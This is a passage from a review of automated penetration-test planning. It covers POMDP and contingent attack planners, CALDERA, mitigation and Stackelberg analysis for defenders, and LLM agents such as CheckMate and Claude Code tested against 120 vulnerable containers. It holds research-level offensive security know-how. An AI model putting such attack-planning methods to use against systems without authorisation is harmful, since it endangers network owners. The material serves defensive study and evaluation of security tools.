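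Exploits can also fail for a shared reason. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012), describe an attacker with one exploit for an antivirus program and another for a different product. Both fail if the machine has a certain memory protection switched on. Capturing the machine earns a reward of 100, and each action subtracts 10. After a scan has shown that the antivirus program is present, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of success, so the expected gain from trying it is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. But if the attacker has already tried the antivirus exploit and failed, the protection is probably on. The second exploit's chance of success is then only about 5%, giving an expected loss of 5, so the attacker's policy is to give up. A classical planner couldn't produce this behaviour, because its plan can't depend on a result that isn't known beforehand.

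### Splitting the network into single machines

The drawback of a POMDP is its size. If one machine has $k$ possible states, $m$ machines have $k^m$. In the simplest tests that Sarraute and colleagues ran, each machine had only three states, but eight machines produced $3^8 + 1 = 6{,}562$ states, including one for the end of the attack. The file describing them was 71 megabytes, and the solver ran out of memory reading it on a computer with 3 gigabytes, so seven machines were the limit. A larger computer would help only a little, since each new machine triples the number of states.

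The solver, SARSOP, already approximated the solution by calculating values for only some beliefs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) states that finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard even for a limited number of steps, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

In their 2012 paper, Sarraute and colleagues therefore used POMDPs only for attacks on single machines and combined the results. Their method, 4AL, is named after its four levels of abstraction. It treats the network as a map of subnetworks joined by firewalls. An intruder who has captured one machine in a subnetwork can reach the others there without crossing a firewall. The four levels are:

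1. 4AL cuts the map wherever every route has to pass through one particular subnetwork. It can then work out the value of each piece separately.
2. Within a piece that has several routes, it lists them and picks the best one to each valuable subnetwork.
3. For each subnetwork on a route, it chooses which machine to attack first through the firewall.
4. For each single machine, it solves a POMDP, and stores the answer in case the same problem comes up again.

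The calculation works backwards from the far end of the network. If an attacker who controls the web server can expect to gain 50, after costs, from going on to attack the database, 4AL adds 50 to the reward for capturing the web server and then solves the web server's POMDP as a separate problem.

Dividing up the map introduces no error, but the second and third levels are approximations. For instance, 4AL commits to one machine as the way into a subnetwork, when it might be better to try the most promising exploit on every machine there first. Sarraute and colleagues call the approximations conservative because they never overestimate what an attack is worth. For a defender, however, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating, because the best attack may be worth more to an intruder than 4AL calculates.

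They tested 4AL on a network structure that Core Security used for industrial testing, with exposed servers, a sensitive area and a large area for ordinary users. For up to six machines, they could compare it with a single POMDP for the whole network. On average, 4AL's attacks were worth 1.96% less, and in the worst case 14.1% less. These figures are noisy because they come from simulated attacks, and with one machine 4AL even appeared to do 1.14% better than the full model. The average loss increased with the size of the network and reached 4.37% at six machines. The loss at 100 machines is unknown because the full model can't be solved for a network that large.

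4AL is fast. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, it always took less than 37 seconds. But Sarraute and colleagues had not yet compared it with the method Core Security was selling, which scanned everything before planning, so they left open how much better 4AL would be in practice.

### Success probabilities instead of configurations

Hoffmann describes a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the planner always knows the current state but can't be sure what an action will do. The model omits the configurations and gives each exploit a fixed probability of success. Core Security already had success statistics that could supply these probabilities, but its commercial planner used them only as part of an exploit's cost.

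The drawback of an MDP is that the simulated attacker doesn't learn from failed exploits. In the two-version example, the MDP gives exploit 1 a 60% chance of working and exploit 2 a 40% chance, and treats them as independent. If exploit 1 fails, exploit 2 is certain to work, but the MDP still puts its chance at 40%. It also calculates a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance that both fail, which is impossible. In the memory protection example, the MDP overestimates the second exploit's chance, leaving it at 20% when it should drop to 5%.

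An MDP planner could also repeat exploit 1 until it worked. In the MDP, three attempts would have a 1 − 0.4³ = 94% chance of success, but on a host with version 2 the exploit would fail every time. To prevent this, Hoffmann allows the attacker to use each exploit only once on each target. He also suggests that when an exploit fails, the planner could rule out others that need the same property. This would restore some of the learning, but it is an open question how close the result would come to a POMDP.

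### A plan for every possibility

Contingent planning considers the possible configurations without assigning them probabilities. A belief is a set of possible states, and a solution is a tree of actions that branches wherever an observation can have more than one result. For the two-version host, the tree could start with the scan and continue with exploit 1 on one branch and exploit 2 on the other. Nobody has to supply the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, but without them the planner can't calculate whether the scan is worth running, or which exploit to try first if there is no scan.

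A contingent plan must normally reach the goal on every branch. Many penetration tests would then have no plan, because some of the possible configurations have no route to the target. Shmaryahu and colleagues therefore let the attacker give up, but only when no remaining configuration has a route. In the small network, this would happen if every exploit against the web server had failed, since that server is the only way in. The planner can't create a hopeless situation in order to stop early, because in this model the attacker's actions don't change the configurations.

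One planner assumes that every untested hop is possible and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route to a target. It then scans the first machine on that route for the property that matters to the most possible vulnerabilities, and tries the exploits that fit the result. After each success, it calculates a new route.

Shmaryahu and colleagues used data from real networks, which they say earlier work on planning for penetration tests had not done. They ran a vulnerability scanner from one machine in each subnet of a large organisation, and once from outside. After they removed the machines without serious vulnerabilities, 35 were left, with about 50 programs and 60 types of vulnerability. To represent an attacker's ignorance, they added operating systems and programs that each machine might have had but didn't. The planner took 116 seconds to produce a plan with 1,435 nodes. For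 a second organisation, with 95 machines, they give 3,270 as both the number of seconds and the number of nodes, so one may be a misprint.

The 116 seconds probably cover only part of what the attacker thought possible. *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, an earlier paper by the same group, reports the same time for a network of about 35 machines. It explains that the planner followed only the scan answers the real machines would have given. The plan therefore branched only on whether an exploit succeeded or failed, and branches for the other possible scan answers would have made it larger.

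To measure the quality of the plans, Shmaryahu and colleagues took small samples from the real data and solved them both ways:

| Machines | Programs | Vulnerabilities | POMDP: seconds | POMDP: reward | Contingent: seconds | Contingent: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 291 | 0.009 | 256 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5.1 | 266 | 0.009 | 247 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 393 | 0.12 | 316 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 587 | 270 | 0.18 | 245 |
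| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3,349 | 139 | 0.19 | 115 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | no solution | – | 0.3 | 104 |

The contingent plans earned 7% to 20% less reward, partly because the planner ignored costs and probabilities when it chose actions. In the fifth row, the planner was more than 17,000 times faster. The reward values are somewhat arbitrary, with 1,000 for capturing a target and a penalty of 1,000 for giving up while a route still existed. Shmaryahu and colleagues consider these numbers the weakest part of their POMDP because they aren't based on data.

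Hoffmann suggests avoiding such numbers by giving the simulated attacker a fixed budget and maximising the probability of reaching the target within it. An owner could then compare attackers with small and large budgets without deciding what a stolen database is worth. The method still requires probabilities, however.

### CALDERA plans, acts and plans again

POMDPs and contingent plans both need a complete list of what might be true. In *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2018), Miller, Alford and colleagues argue that a real intruder can't write such a list. They work at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, on CALDERA, a program that imitates an attacker already inside a network. Such attackers often use a system's normal functions instead of exploits. They may also extract stored passwords from a machine and find that some belong to accounts they didn't know existed. Miller and colleagues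 call this unbounded uncertainty, because the attacker can't list an action's possible results before taking it.

CALDERA therefore doesn't try to plan the whole attack in advance. It repeats a cycle:

1. It updates its record of the known facts.
2. It finds the actions whose preconditions hold.
3. It builds possible plans that start with these actions.
4. It gives each plan a score.
5. It carries out the first action of the best plan and discards the rest.
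6. It observes the result, and starts again unless it has reached the goal.

The score of a plan with actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R(a_i)}{i}$$

where $R(a_i)$ is a reward that the designers set for each type of action. A plan with rewards of 6 and then 2 scores 6 + 2/2 = 7, while the same actions in the opposite order score 2 + 6/2 = 5. The formula favours plans that do something valuable soon, which makes sense when the later steps are likely to change.

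The hard part is planning the steps after a discovery, because they depend on what the attacker finds. In Miller and colleagues' first experiments, the planner generated complete networks that fitted the known facts, made a plan for each, and chose the next action by majority vote. This did better in simulation than a fixed order of actions, but building whole networks was slow, and each guess could add an error. The researchers got better results by guessing only a few missing facts, such as who administers a known machine. Even this was too much work with CALDERA's detailed model, in which a single running program has 15 fields.

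The method finally adopted in CALDERA uses no guesses about the particular network. When the planner considers a search for other machines, it assumes the search will find one new machine and continues planning with this placeholder. After CALDERA carries out the search, it plans again with the real list.

With this method, CALDERA took over entire lab networks, though Miller and colleagues had not tested it rigorously. The number of plans grows very quickly with their length, so the method works only for smaller problems. Directing CALDERA at a particular machine would also take considerable manual work on the rewards. Because CALDERA learns by acting, it has to run on the real network. One run shows the network's owner a single attack, which depends on what CALDERA happened to find, while a plan tree covers many possible attacks without acting on any machine.

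### Where do the initial probabilities come from?

CALDERA and contingent planning do not need probabilities, but a POMDP needs an initial belief $b_0$ before the attack begins. How much an error in $b_0$ matters depends on the decision. Suppose the host in the scanning example has version 1 with a true probability of 0.9, but the planner uses 0.6. The planner will scan first, for a total cost of 12, which is slightly more than the average cost of 11 for trying exploit 1 first.

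An error can do more harm when the planner is deciding whether to give up. If a machine is worth 100 and an exploit costs 10, the exploit is worth trying when its chance of success is above 10%. If the true chance is 12% but the model uses 8%, the simulated attacker gives up where a well-informed one would continue, and the owner sees no attack on that machine.

Sarraute and colleagues started from the previous penetration test. They assumed that it had established every configuration exactly, and that each program then had a certain probability of being updated each day. If $v_0$ lists the probabilities of a program's versions on the day of the last test, and the matrix $U$ contains the daily probabilities of moving from one version to another, then after $t$ days the probabilities are

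$$v_t = U^t v_0$$

For example, if the last test found version 1 and there is a 1.7% chance each day that someone installs version 2, the probability that version 1 is still there after 30 days is 0.983^30, or about 0.6. This would produce the belief in the scanning example. Uncertainty grows at first, then shrinks as time passes and every program almost certainly has its latest version. The solver's running times in the workshop paper rose and fell in the same way.

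This method is sensible for an owner who tests regularly, but its daily probabilities were estimated by hand. It also treats each machine separately, so it doesn't account for central updates, which mean that finding an old version on one machine makes an old version on the others more likely. Sarraute and colleagues named both problems as subjects for further research. An outside attacker also wouldn't have the report of the last test.

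In 2015, Hoffmann suggested using the results of the scans that attackers commonly run, but considered the question "still wide open". For their small POMDPs, Shmaryahu and colleagues counted how often each combination occurred in their scan:

$$\Pr(o, s, v) = \Pr(o)\,\Pr(s \mid o)\,\Pr(v \mid s)$$

Here $o$ is an operating system, $s$ a program and $v$ a vulnerability. If half the machines run a given operating system, 40% of those have a given program, and 10% of those copies have a given vulnerability, the combination has a probability of 2%. The probabilities come from a real network, but only one organisation's, and the scanner listed possible vulnerabilities without checking that an exploit would work. They also reflect what the owner could find out from inside the network, which may be more than an attacker would know.

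More recent work often replaces the explicit belief with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) describes programs trained to gain complete control of two sensitive machines in a simulated network. The simulator generated a new network for every attempt, with five to eight machines and new operating systems and services, so that a program couldn't memorise one network. Of the several ways of handling hidden information that were compared, adding a summary of earlier observations to each new one worked better than using more complex neural networks with a built-in memory, and the programs learned up to four times faster. Such a summary partly replaces a belief state and doesn't require calculating probabilities.

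The program that generates the networks still contains probabilities, however. If it installs an old version on 60% of the machines, the policy will adapt to that figure, whether or not it is true of real companies. Standard approximate POMDP solvers have the same limitation. According to *Belief-State Engine*, they still need to be given the model's probabilities or a simulator, and learning the model from data is a separate line of research.

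## How do defenders use attack planning to decide what to fix?

An attack plan shows the owner one way into the network, but not which repairs are worth paying for. Boddy and colleagues blocked one attack after another by hand in Bob's office, which works but may cost more than necessary. In *Simulated Penetration Testing and Mitigation Analysis*, Backes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) call the step after the test arguably the most important one, but say it has no rigorous foundation. In practice, they write, testers judge each weakness more or less in isolation and often leave the repairs to the customer.

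Mitigation analysis lets a defender test fixes on the planner's model of the network before making them in the real one. A program applies a set of fixes to the model, plans the best attack on the result, and compares that attack with the best attacks under other sets of fixes.

### Three fixes for the small network

Suppose the company with the web server (W), the workstation (A) and the database (D) could make three fixes, with costs in days of work:

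- Repairing the flaw on A costs 1 and removes the hop from W to A.
- A firewall rule costs 2 and removes the hop from W to D.
- Repairing the flaw on D costs 4, because the database has to go offline, and removes both hops into D.

| Fixes | Cost to the defender | Cheapest attack on D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 |
| Repair A | 1 | 50 |
| Firewall rule | 2 | 30 |
| Repair A and firewall rule | 3 | No attack |
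| Repair D | 4 | No attack |

The other three sets combine the repair of D with something else, so they cost more than 4 and achieve nothing extra. The firewall rule is useless by itself because the cheapest attack doesn't use that hop, so someone who judged each fix in isolation would have rejected it. But once A is safe, the rule closes the last route to the database.

Let $L$ be the defender's cost and $F$ the cost of the attacker's cheapest plan, with $F = \infty$ if there is no plan. A set of fixes with costs $(L, F)$ dominates another with $(L', F')$ if

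$$L \le L' \quad\text{and}\quad F \ge F'$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The sets that no other set dominates make up the Pareto frontier. Here it consists of (0, 30), (1, 50) and (3, ∞). The frontier doesn't tell the company how much to spend, but it gives the best purchase for any budget. With two days available, the company should repair A and save the other day.

In this analysis, the defender moves first, and the attacker sees the result and replies with the best possible plan. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described markets with a leader and followers in 1934. *Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) made this a general form of planning, in which each task has one set of actions for the leader and another for the follower. Its examples also include a saboteur who closes roads to delay deliveries.

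Because there is only one exchange of moves, the defender can't react to an attack in progress. Planning that reaction is a separate task called incident-response planning. Its initial state lists the machines the intruder already controls, its actions are the defender's, and its goal is a clean network that still works. The order of the steps matters. If the intruder controls W and A, reinstalling A with the same flaw achieves little, because the intruder can retake it from W at a cost of 10. The defender has to repair the flaw or cut the connection before the intruder can use it again.

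### From chances of success to costs

Backes and colleagues measure an attack by its probability of success instead of its cost. A classical planner adds up costs, while the probability that several independent exploits all work is a product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the program gives each exploit with success probability $p$ the cost

$$c = -\log p$$

Two exploits with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 have costs of 0.69 and 0.22, which total 0.92 when added before rounding. A single exploit with a probability of 0.3 has a cost of 1.20. The planner therefore chooses the two exploits, which have a 0.4 probability of both succeeding.

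This method finds the sequence of actions most likely to succeed, which Backes and colleagues call a critical attack path. It counts the attack as a failure if any step fails, although a real attacker would then try something else. Calculating a complete policy for such an attacker was feasible only for networks of up to 25 machines.

The simplification can hide the value of a fix. Suppose two independent exploits each have a 50% chance of capturing the web server. An attacker who can try both succeeds 75% of the time, and repairing one of the flaws reduces this to 50%. The critical path uses only one exploit, so the analysis gives 50% before and after the repair and shows no benefit.

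### Searching through sets of fixes

With $n$ independent fixes, there are $2^n$ possible sets, and each may need its own attack plan. The basic search has two levels:

1. The program starts with the unrepaired network and uses an optimal planner to find the cheapest attack.
2. It adds this result to the frontier unless an earlier result dominates it, and removes any earlier results that the new one dominates.
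3. It applies each available fix in turn, skipping any network it has already reached at the same or a lower cost.
4. It repeats the process for each new network until none are left.

Three shortcuts avoid most of the computation. If the previous attack still works after a fix, the attacker's best plan can't be any worse for the attacker than before, so the planner doesn't need to run again. Once the program finds a set of fixes that leaves no attack, it can discard all sets that cost more. Finally, it only needs to consider fixes that would break the current best attack, and fixes that enable or interfere with those.

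In the small network, the best attack initially goes through the workstation, so the program ignores the firewall rule and tries repairing A. The best attack then uses the hop from W to D, which makes the firewall rule relevant. Repairing A and adding the rule together block every attack at a total cost of 3, so the program doesn't consider repairing D, which costs 4. It has run the attack planner three times instead of eight.

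### Building the model

The input comes largely from existing tools. The vulnerability scanner Nessus lists the flaws on each machine, and the US National Vulnerability Database gives their effects. The user describes the connections between machines in a separate file. Without that file, the program treats every machine as able to reach every other.

The first list of fixes contains all known patches and a firewall at every possible position, with each firewall costing as much as five patches. After seeing the results, the user can remove a patch from the list if it is incompatible with other software, or correct a cost, and run the analysis again.

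The first use of a fix can have a different cost from later uses. Suppose a patch costs 20 to develop for the first machine and 1 for each additional one, while a local workaround costs 5 per machine. The workaround is cheaper for up to four machines, and the patch is cheaper for five or more. For four machines, the workaround costs 20 and the patch 23; for five, the workaround costs 25 and the patch 24.

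The success probabilities are rough. The vulnerability database rates the complexity of an attack as low, medium or high, and Backes and colleagues convert these ratings into probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The order looks like a misprint, because low-complexity attacks should be the most likely to succeed. Users can replace the numbers with their own.

### Results on simulated networks

Backes and colleagues tested the analysis on generated networks with real vulnerabilities from the database. Each problem had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. With an average of five vulnerabilities and five fixes per machine, the program computed the whole frontier for more than half of the problems with up to 800 machines. A network of that size has about 4,000 fixes, so the shortcuts must have removed nearly all possible sets of fixes.

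When the defender's budget rose from the smallest useful amount to 2.5 times as much, the share of problems the program solved fell by almost 20 percentage points. The attacker's budget hardly mattered, which surprised the researchers. Success also depended on luck. The program often ran out of time unless it found a cheap and effective set of fixes early, which let it discard most of the others.

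*Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis* (2019), a revised version of the paper, reports the same simulated experiments. These experiments show how large a problem the program can handle, but not whether its advice would improve a real company's security.

Speicher and colleagues ran a broader test on 3,263 problems from five domains. The penetration testing problems came from 36 networks of 50 to 600 machines, where the defender could close ports or patch software. The number of available fixes strongly affected the search's performance on these problems. Even with only four fixes, the search without any shortcuts did much worse than the versions with shortcuts.

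They also tried a faster version, in which the attacker's planner looks for any plan instead of the lowest-cost one. In penetration testing, this solved few additional problems, because finding the attacks wasn't the bottleneck. Accepting any plan also makes the frontier unreliable. In the small network, the planner might find only the direct route through W to D, at a cost of 50. The unrepaired network would then seem safer than it is, and repairing A would seem to achieve nothing.

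In *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing* (2021), Torralba, Speicher and colleagues reuse more of the information from each attack. When the planner finds an attack, their program identifies the network facts it depends on, then discards together all sets of fixes that leave those facts unchanged. The program also doesn't search for the lowest-cost attack when any attack of low enough cost will do. For example, once repairing A at a cost of 1 has raised the attacker's cost to 50, the program can reject the firewall rule alone, which costs 2, if it finds any attack that costs 50 or less with that rule in place.

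With the same underlying planner, the two programs solved these numbers of penetration testing problems:

| Test set | Problems | Older search | New search, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 213 | 201 | 168 |
| New | 234 | 234 | 234 |
| New, attacker seeks maximum damage | 234 | 180 | 217 |

The new program did worse on the original set because its compact way of storing many networks together works poorly with very many variables. But the original problems weren't very informative. Their frontiers averaged 1.26 entries and never had more than two, so in about three quarters of the solved problems the defender's only sensible choice was to do nothing.

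Even the faster program may need an enormous amount of time in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) proves that deciding whether the defender can leave the attacker with no plan is, in general, no harder than classical planning, which is very hard in general. The result also doesn't limit how many sets a program may have to try, because the program can reuse the same memory for each one.

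### An attacker with several targets

The third test set in the table addresses a weakness in the earlier goals. Suppose the workstation also holds secrets. If the attacker's goal is to capture both A and D, repairing A makes the goal impossible, so the frontier ends there at a cost of 1, even though the attacker can still reach the customer records at a cost of 50. If the goal is to capture either machine, repairing D seems worthless, because the lowest-cost attack is still the one on A, at 20.

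Torralba and colleagues instead give each target a value and let the attacker maximise the total value minus the cost of the attack. If D is worth 100 and A is worth 30, the attacker can gain 130 − 30 = 100 from the unrepaired network. Repairing A reduces this to 100 − 50 = 50, and repairing D reduces it to 30 − 20 = 10. Each repair is now scored by the damage it prevents. With such goals, the average frontier for penetration testing grew from 1.71 entries to 3.51, so the defender had more real choices. However, someone has to decide what each machine is worth.

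### Defences for the whole web

*Pareto-Optimal Defenses for the Web Infrastructure* (Di Tizio, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to the 5,000 most visited websites. A website's security depends on many outsiders, including the name servers that translate its address and the companies that supply scripts for its pages. An attacker who controls one of them may be able to change what visitors see.

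The general Stackelberg search ran for several days and handled only about 50 websites before it ran out of its 88 gigabytes of memory, so Di Tizio and colleagues built a more specialised program. It stores all the possible attacks as a graph, removes the connections that a defence would block, and checks which websites the attacker can still reach. This works because no step in these attacks prevents another. The program handled about 71,000 pieces of infrastructure and 2.2 million attacker actions.

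To make this manageable, it treats each of nine kinds of defence as a policy for the whole web, which leaves only 2^9 = 512 combinations. Choosing separately for each website might give a better result, but would be harder to put into practice.

One test imitated a 2018 theft in which attackers redirected visitors from the cryptocurrency site MyEtherWallet to a copy of it. The simulated attackers controlled more than 1,500 Amazon name servers and could affect 2% of all visits to the 5,000 sites. The best response was to enforce encrypted connections, both for the websites and for the scripts they load. DNSSEC, which protects name servers' answers against tampering, had no effect because the attackers controlled the servers.

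Across the attackers, the best defences could protect up to 13% of visits at a relatively modest cost. Encryption and similar measures on the websites were generally better value than expensive changes to the internet's infrastructure. This ranking depends on cost estimates based on incomplete data, so Di Tizio and colleagues published a tool that lets others enter their own.

### Changing the actions themselves

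Stackelberg planning requires someone to list the possible fixes. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for them itself. The planning task's goal is something that should never happen, and the program looks for the fewest changes to the actions that make that goal unreachable.

It allows three kinds of change: adding a precondition, removing a fact that an action makes true, and adding a fact that an action makes false. In the form of planning used here, none of these can create a new plan, so a repair can't open another route to the same goal. Pozanco and colleagues present three methods:

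- The program lists every plan that doesn't visit the same state twice, then solves an optimisation problem to find the fewest changes that block all of them.
- The program asks a planner for one plan, tries changes that would break it, and asks again. Breadth-first search tries all single changes before any pairs, so its first solution has the fewest changes. Depth-first search keeps adding changes along one branch and is faster, but may use too many. A third version uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method in APEX.
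- The program picks the goal fact that the fewest actions can make true, and removes it from the effects of all those actions. It doesn't need to search at all.

In the small network, the third method would remove "controls D" from both hops into the database, which takes two changes. Blocking the hop from the internet to the web server would take only one, because every attack begins with that hop.

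Pozanco and colleagues tested the methods on 90 tasks, with 30 minutes for each. Forty were artificial graphs with 8 to 64 plans, and fifty came from standard planning domains such as stacking blocks and controlling satellites. None came from security, although they give security as one of the main reasons for the work.

| Method | Tasks solved, of 90 | Always the fewest changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one goal fact | 90 | No |
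| Block up to 100 plans | 49 | Only if there are no others |
| Depth-first search, up to 15 changes | 43 | No |
| Breadth-first search | 42 | Yes |
| Block up to 10,000 plans | 40 | Only if there are no others |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33 | No |

The simplest method solved every task but often made more changes than necessary. On the artificial graphs with 64 plans, it made 64 changes in 11 seconds, while the method that lists all plans made 40 in about 17 minutes.

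The repair with the fewest changes may not be the best one. Some solutions disabled an action by adding a precondition that could never be true, such as a block standing on itself. In a company, that might mean switching off the web server. The definition of a solution doesn't require the system to remain useful, though users can restrict which changes the program may make. Stackelberg planning avoids most of this problem because its fixes are changes an administrator can make, each with a cost.

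### What does "no attack" mean?

All these methods can end with a network for which the planner finds no attack. As in Bob's office, this result proves that no plan exists only if the planner completed its search rather than running out of time. Speicher and colleagues included a technique for proving that no plan exists, even in the version that didn't look for the cheapest attacks.

The user also has to trust that the planner has no errors. Pozanco and colleagues checked their repairs by running a planner again, but it was the same planner that one of their methods had used to list the plans. An unsolvability certificate, which Eriksson, Röger and Helmert described in 2017, allows an independent check. In one form, it gives a set of states $C$ with three properties:

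- The initial state is in $C$.
- No state in $C$ satisfies the goal.
- Every action that is applicable in a state in $C$ leads to another state in $C$.

These properties mean that no sequence of actions can reach the goal. For the small network with A repaired and the firewall rule in place, $C$ can be the set of all states in which the attacker controls neither A nor D. The attack starts in $C$, and the goal is outside it. The hop from the internet to W stays inside $C$, and the hop from A to D is impossible because it requires control of A. A small program can check this without repeating the search or trusting the planner. In a large task, $C$ needs a short description like this one, since a list of all its states could be too long to check.

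However, the certificate applies only to the model. In Backes and colleagues' analysis, the attacker can have a limited budget, so a success probability of zero may mean only that no attack works with, say, three exploits or fewer. Their automatically built models also leave out flaws that an attacker can use only from an account on the same machine, which excludes many exploits that raise privileges. The models can also produce attacks that wouldn't work, because they assume that any flaw that lets an attacker alter data gives full control of the machine.

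An undiscovered flaw is missing from the model too, unless the user adds it as a guess. So is a forgotten connection. If the database has a second network cable that leads straight to the internet and the problem model omits it, the certificate will still pass every check.

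## What do language models add to attack planning?

A forgotten connection or program often leaves traces on the network, perhaps in an error message, on a web page or in an administrator's notes. A human tester might notice these traces, but the planners described so far mostly couldn't, because they need their facts in a fixed format. A large language model (LLM) can read such text and write commands. An LLM agent is an LLM that chooses actions, runs tools and reads the results in a loop.

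### Planner, executor and perceptor

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, divide an automated penetration tester into three parts:

- The planner works out which actions are possible now and which of them is the most promising.
- The executor turns the chosen action into an exact command and runs it.
- The perceptor turns the output of the tools into information that the planner can use.

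The older systems had capable planners, but their executors and perceptors were limited. Core Security's executor could launch only the exploits in its own framework, and its perceptor was a program that translated that framework's scans. ChainReactor left execution to people.

A scan of the web server (W) might return the text of its home page, with a line at the bottom that gives the name and version of the program that runs the site. A fixed rule can extract the version only if a programmer expected it to be there, but an LLM can usually find it anywhere on the page and record it as a fact.

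An LLM can also write the domain model before the test begins. *From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes AURORA, a system in which an LLM reads the documentation of attack tools and turns each command into a PDDL action with preconditions and effects. The model had more than 1,800 actions and 900 kinds of facts. Core Security had about as many actions in 2010, but they all came from the company's own exploits, while AURORA drew on several public toolkits and included what an intruder does after breaking in. A classical planner combined the actions into more than 300 attack chains, which people still had to carry out. In a user study, AURORA cut the time non-experts needed to construct a chain by over 90%.

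### Plans in text, trees and logic

In the simplest LLM agents, the model plans in ordinary text. It receives the goal and a record of the test so far, and writes the next step. Nobody has to define facts or actions. But the record grows with every command, and an LLM can lose track of what it found earlier. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMs repeat attacks that have already failed and invent plausible names for tools that don't exist.

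APT-Agent, the system that Li and colleagues built, compares each name with a database of 3,253 real modules from Metasploit. It measures the similarity of two names $x$ and $y$ as

$$\mathrm{sim}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{d(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

where $d(x, y)$ is the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other, and $|x|$ is the length of $x$. If the LLM writes `file_reader` and the real name is `file_read`, the two differ by 2 characters out of 11, so their similarity is 0.82. APT-Agent substitutes the most similar real name. This guarantees that the tool exists, but not that it is the right one.

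APT-Agent also keeps a short log of each command and whether it worked, to stop the LLM from repeating itself. On a practice machine with seven vulnerable services, APT-Agent succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 19% for PentestGPT, an earlier LLM system. The machine is a popular teaching target, so the LLM's training data probably included solutions to it.

PentestGPT keeps its plan as a tree, in which a large task such as "examine the web server" branches into smaller ones. VulnBot, another LLM system, uses a graph, which can also show that one task depends on several others. For example, if the hop from W to D required a password stored on A, the graph could connect "log in to D" to both "control W" and "get the password". A tree or graph is easier to follow than a long record, but the LLM writes it, and no separate program catches the mistake if the LLM leaves out the password or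 marks a failed task as done.

A symbolic planner, such as one that reads PDDL, enforces each action's preconditions, so the LLM can't skip one. The LLM may still supply a wrong fact.

### How CheckMate works

CheckMate, the system that Wang and colleagues built, combines a symbolic planner with LLMs in the other two roles. It works in a loop:

1. The state $S$ starts with whatever the tester knows, which may be only the target's address.
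2. For every action in the domain model, the planner looks for a sequence of steps that leads to it from $S$. It puts the first step of each sequence on a list.
3. An LLM chooses one step from the list.
4. An LLM agent carries it out.
5. CheckMate adds the new facts to $S$ and starts again, until it reaches the goal or has no actions left.

If the planner can already find a complete route to the goal, CheckMate simply follows it.

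The fifth step is the main change from classical planning, in which an action's effects are part of the domain model. CheckMate lets an action have an open effect, which remains unknown until the action is over. If $a$ is the action and $o$ is its output, the new state is

$$S' = S \cup \begin{cases} \mathit{eff}(a) & \text{if the effects are known in advance} \\ P(o) & \text{if they are open} \end{cases}$$

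where $P(o)$ stands for the facts that the perceptor finds in the output. When a tool produces its output in a fixed format, simple rules can extract the facts. Otherwise an LLM does it.

In the earlier example of a host with version 1 or version 2 of a program, a contingent plan has a branch for each version, so someone has to list the versions beforehand. CheckMate can run the scan first and record whatever version it finds, even one that nobody expected. This partly addresses the unbounded uncertainty that Miller and colleagues described. But the planner can't predict what follows an open effect. A POMDP could calculate that a scan with a cost of 2 would reduce later costs by 4 on average, while CheckMate relies on the LLM's general knowledge to judge whether the scan is worthwhile.

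CheckMate also gives the executor less freedom than an ordinary LLM agent has. Each action comes with a template for its command, and the planner fills in details such as the target's address and the name of the exploit. This leaves the LLM little opportunity to invent such details, so CheckMate has less need for a correction step like APT-Agent's.

### The test on 120 targets

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 programs picked at random from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable programs that each run in a separate container. They disguised the programs so that an LLM wouldn't recognise the collection. They measured progress by 11 milestones, including finding the open ports (the first), obtaining an exploit (the fourth) and controlling a command line with an ordinary user's rights (the seventh).

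The researchers first ran seven existing systems with as little human help as possible. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did much better than the others when it used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, even though it wasn't designed for penetration testing. PentestAgent, which was built for that purpose, got no further than the fourth milestone. Claude Code's result depended on both the agent and the model. When the researchers replaced either one, the resulting system failed to confirm an exploitable weakness on any target.

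But Claude Code's methods were haphazard. It scanned every port in one test and only the 1,000 most common ones in another. It would download an exploit, then drop it to write a different one. It often wrote its own scripts even though specialised tools were available.

CheckMate reached the seventh milestone in 88% of its attempts. Wang and colleagues report an improvement over Claude Code of more than 20%, but they don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the figure refers to the seventh milestone, Claude Code reached it in at most 68% of attempts if they mean percentage points, or at most 73% if they mean a relative increase.

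CheckMate was also cheaper, faster and more consistent:

| | CheckMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | $0.68 | about $1.45 |
| Average minutes per task | 7.75 | about 17 |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
| Variation in cost | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time | 0.093 | 0.325 |

Claude Code's cost and time are calculated from the reported savings of 53% and 54%. The variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The costs and times cover 20 tasks that both systems could solve, so they exclude what Claude Code spent on targets it never captured.

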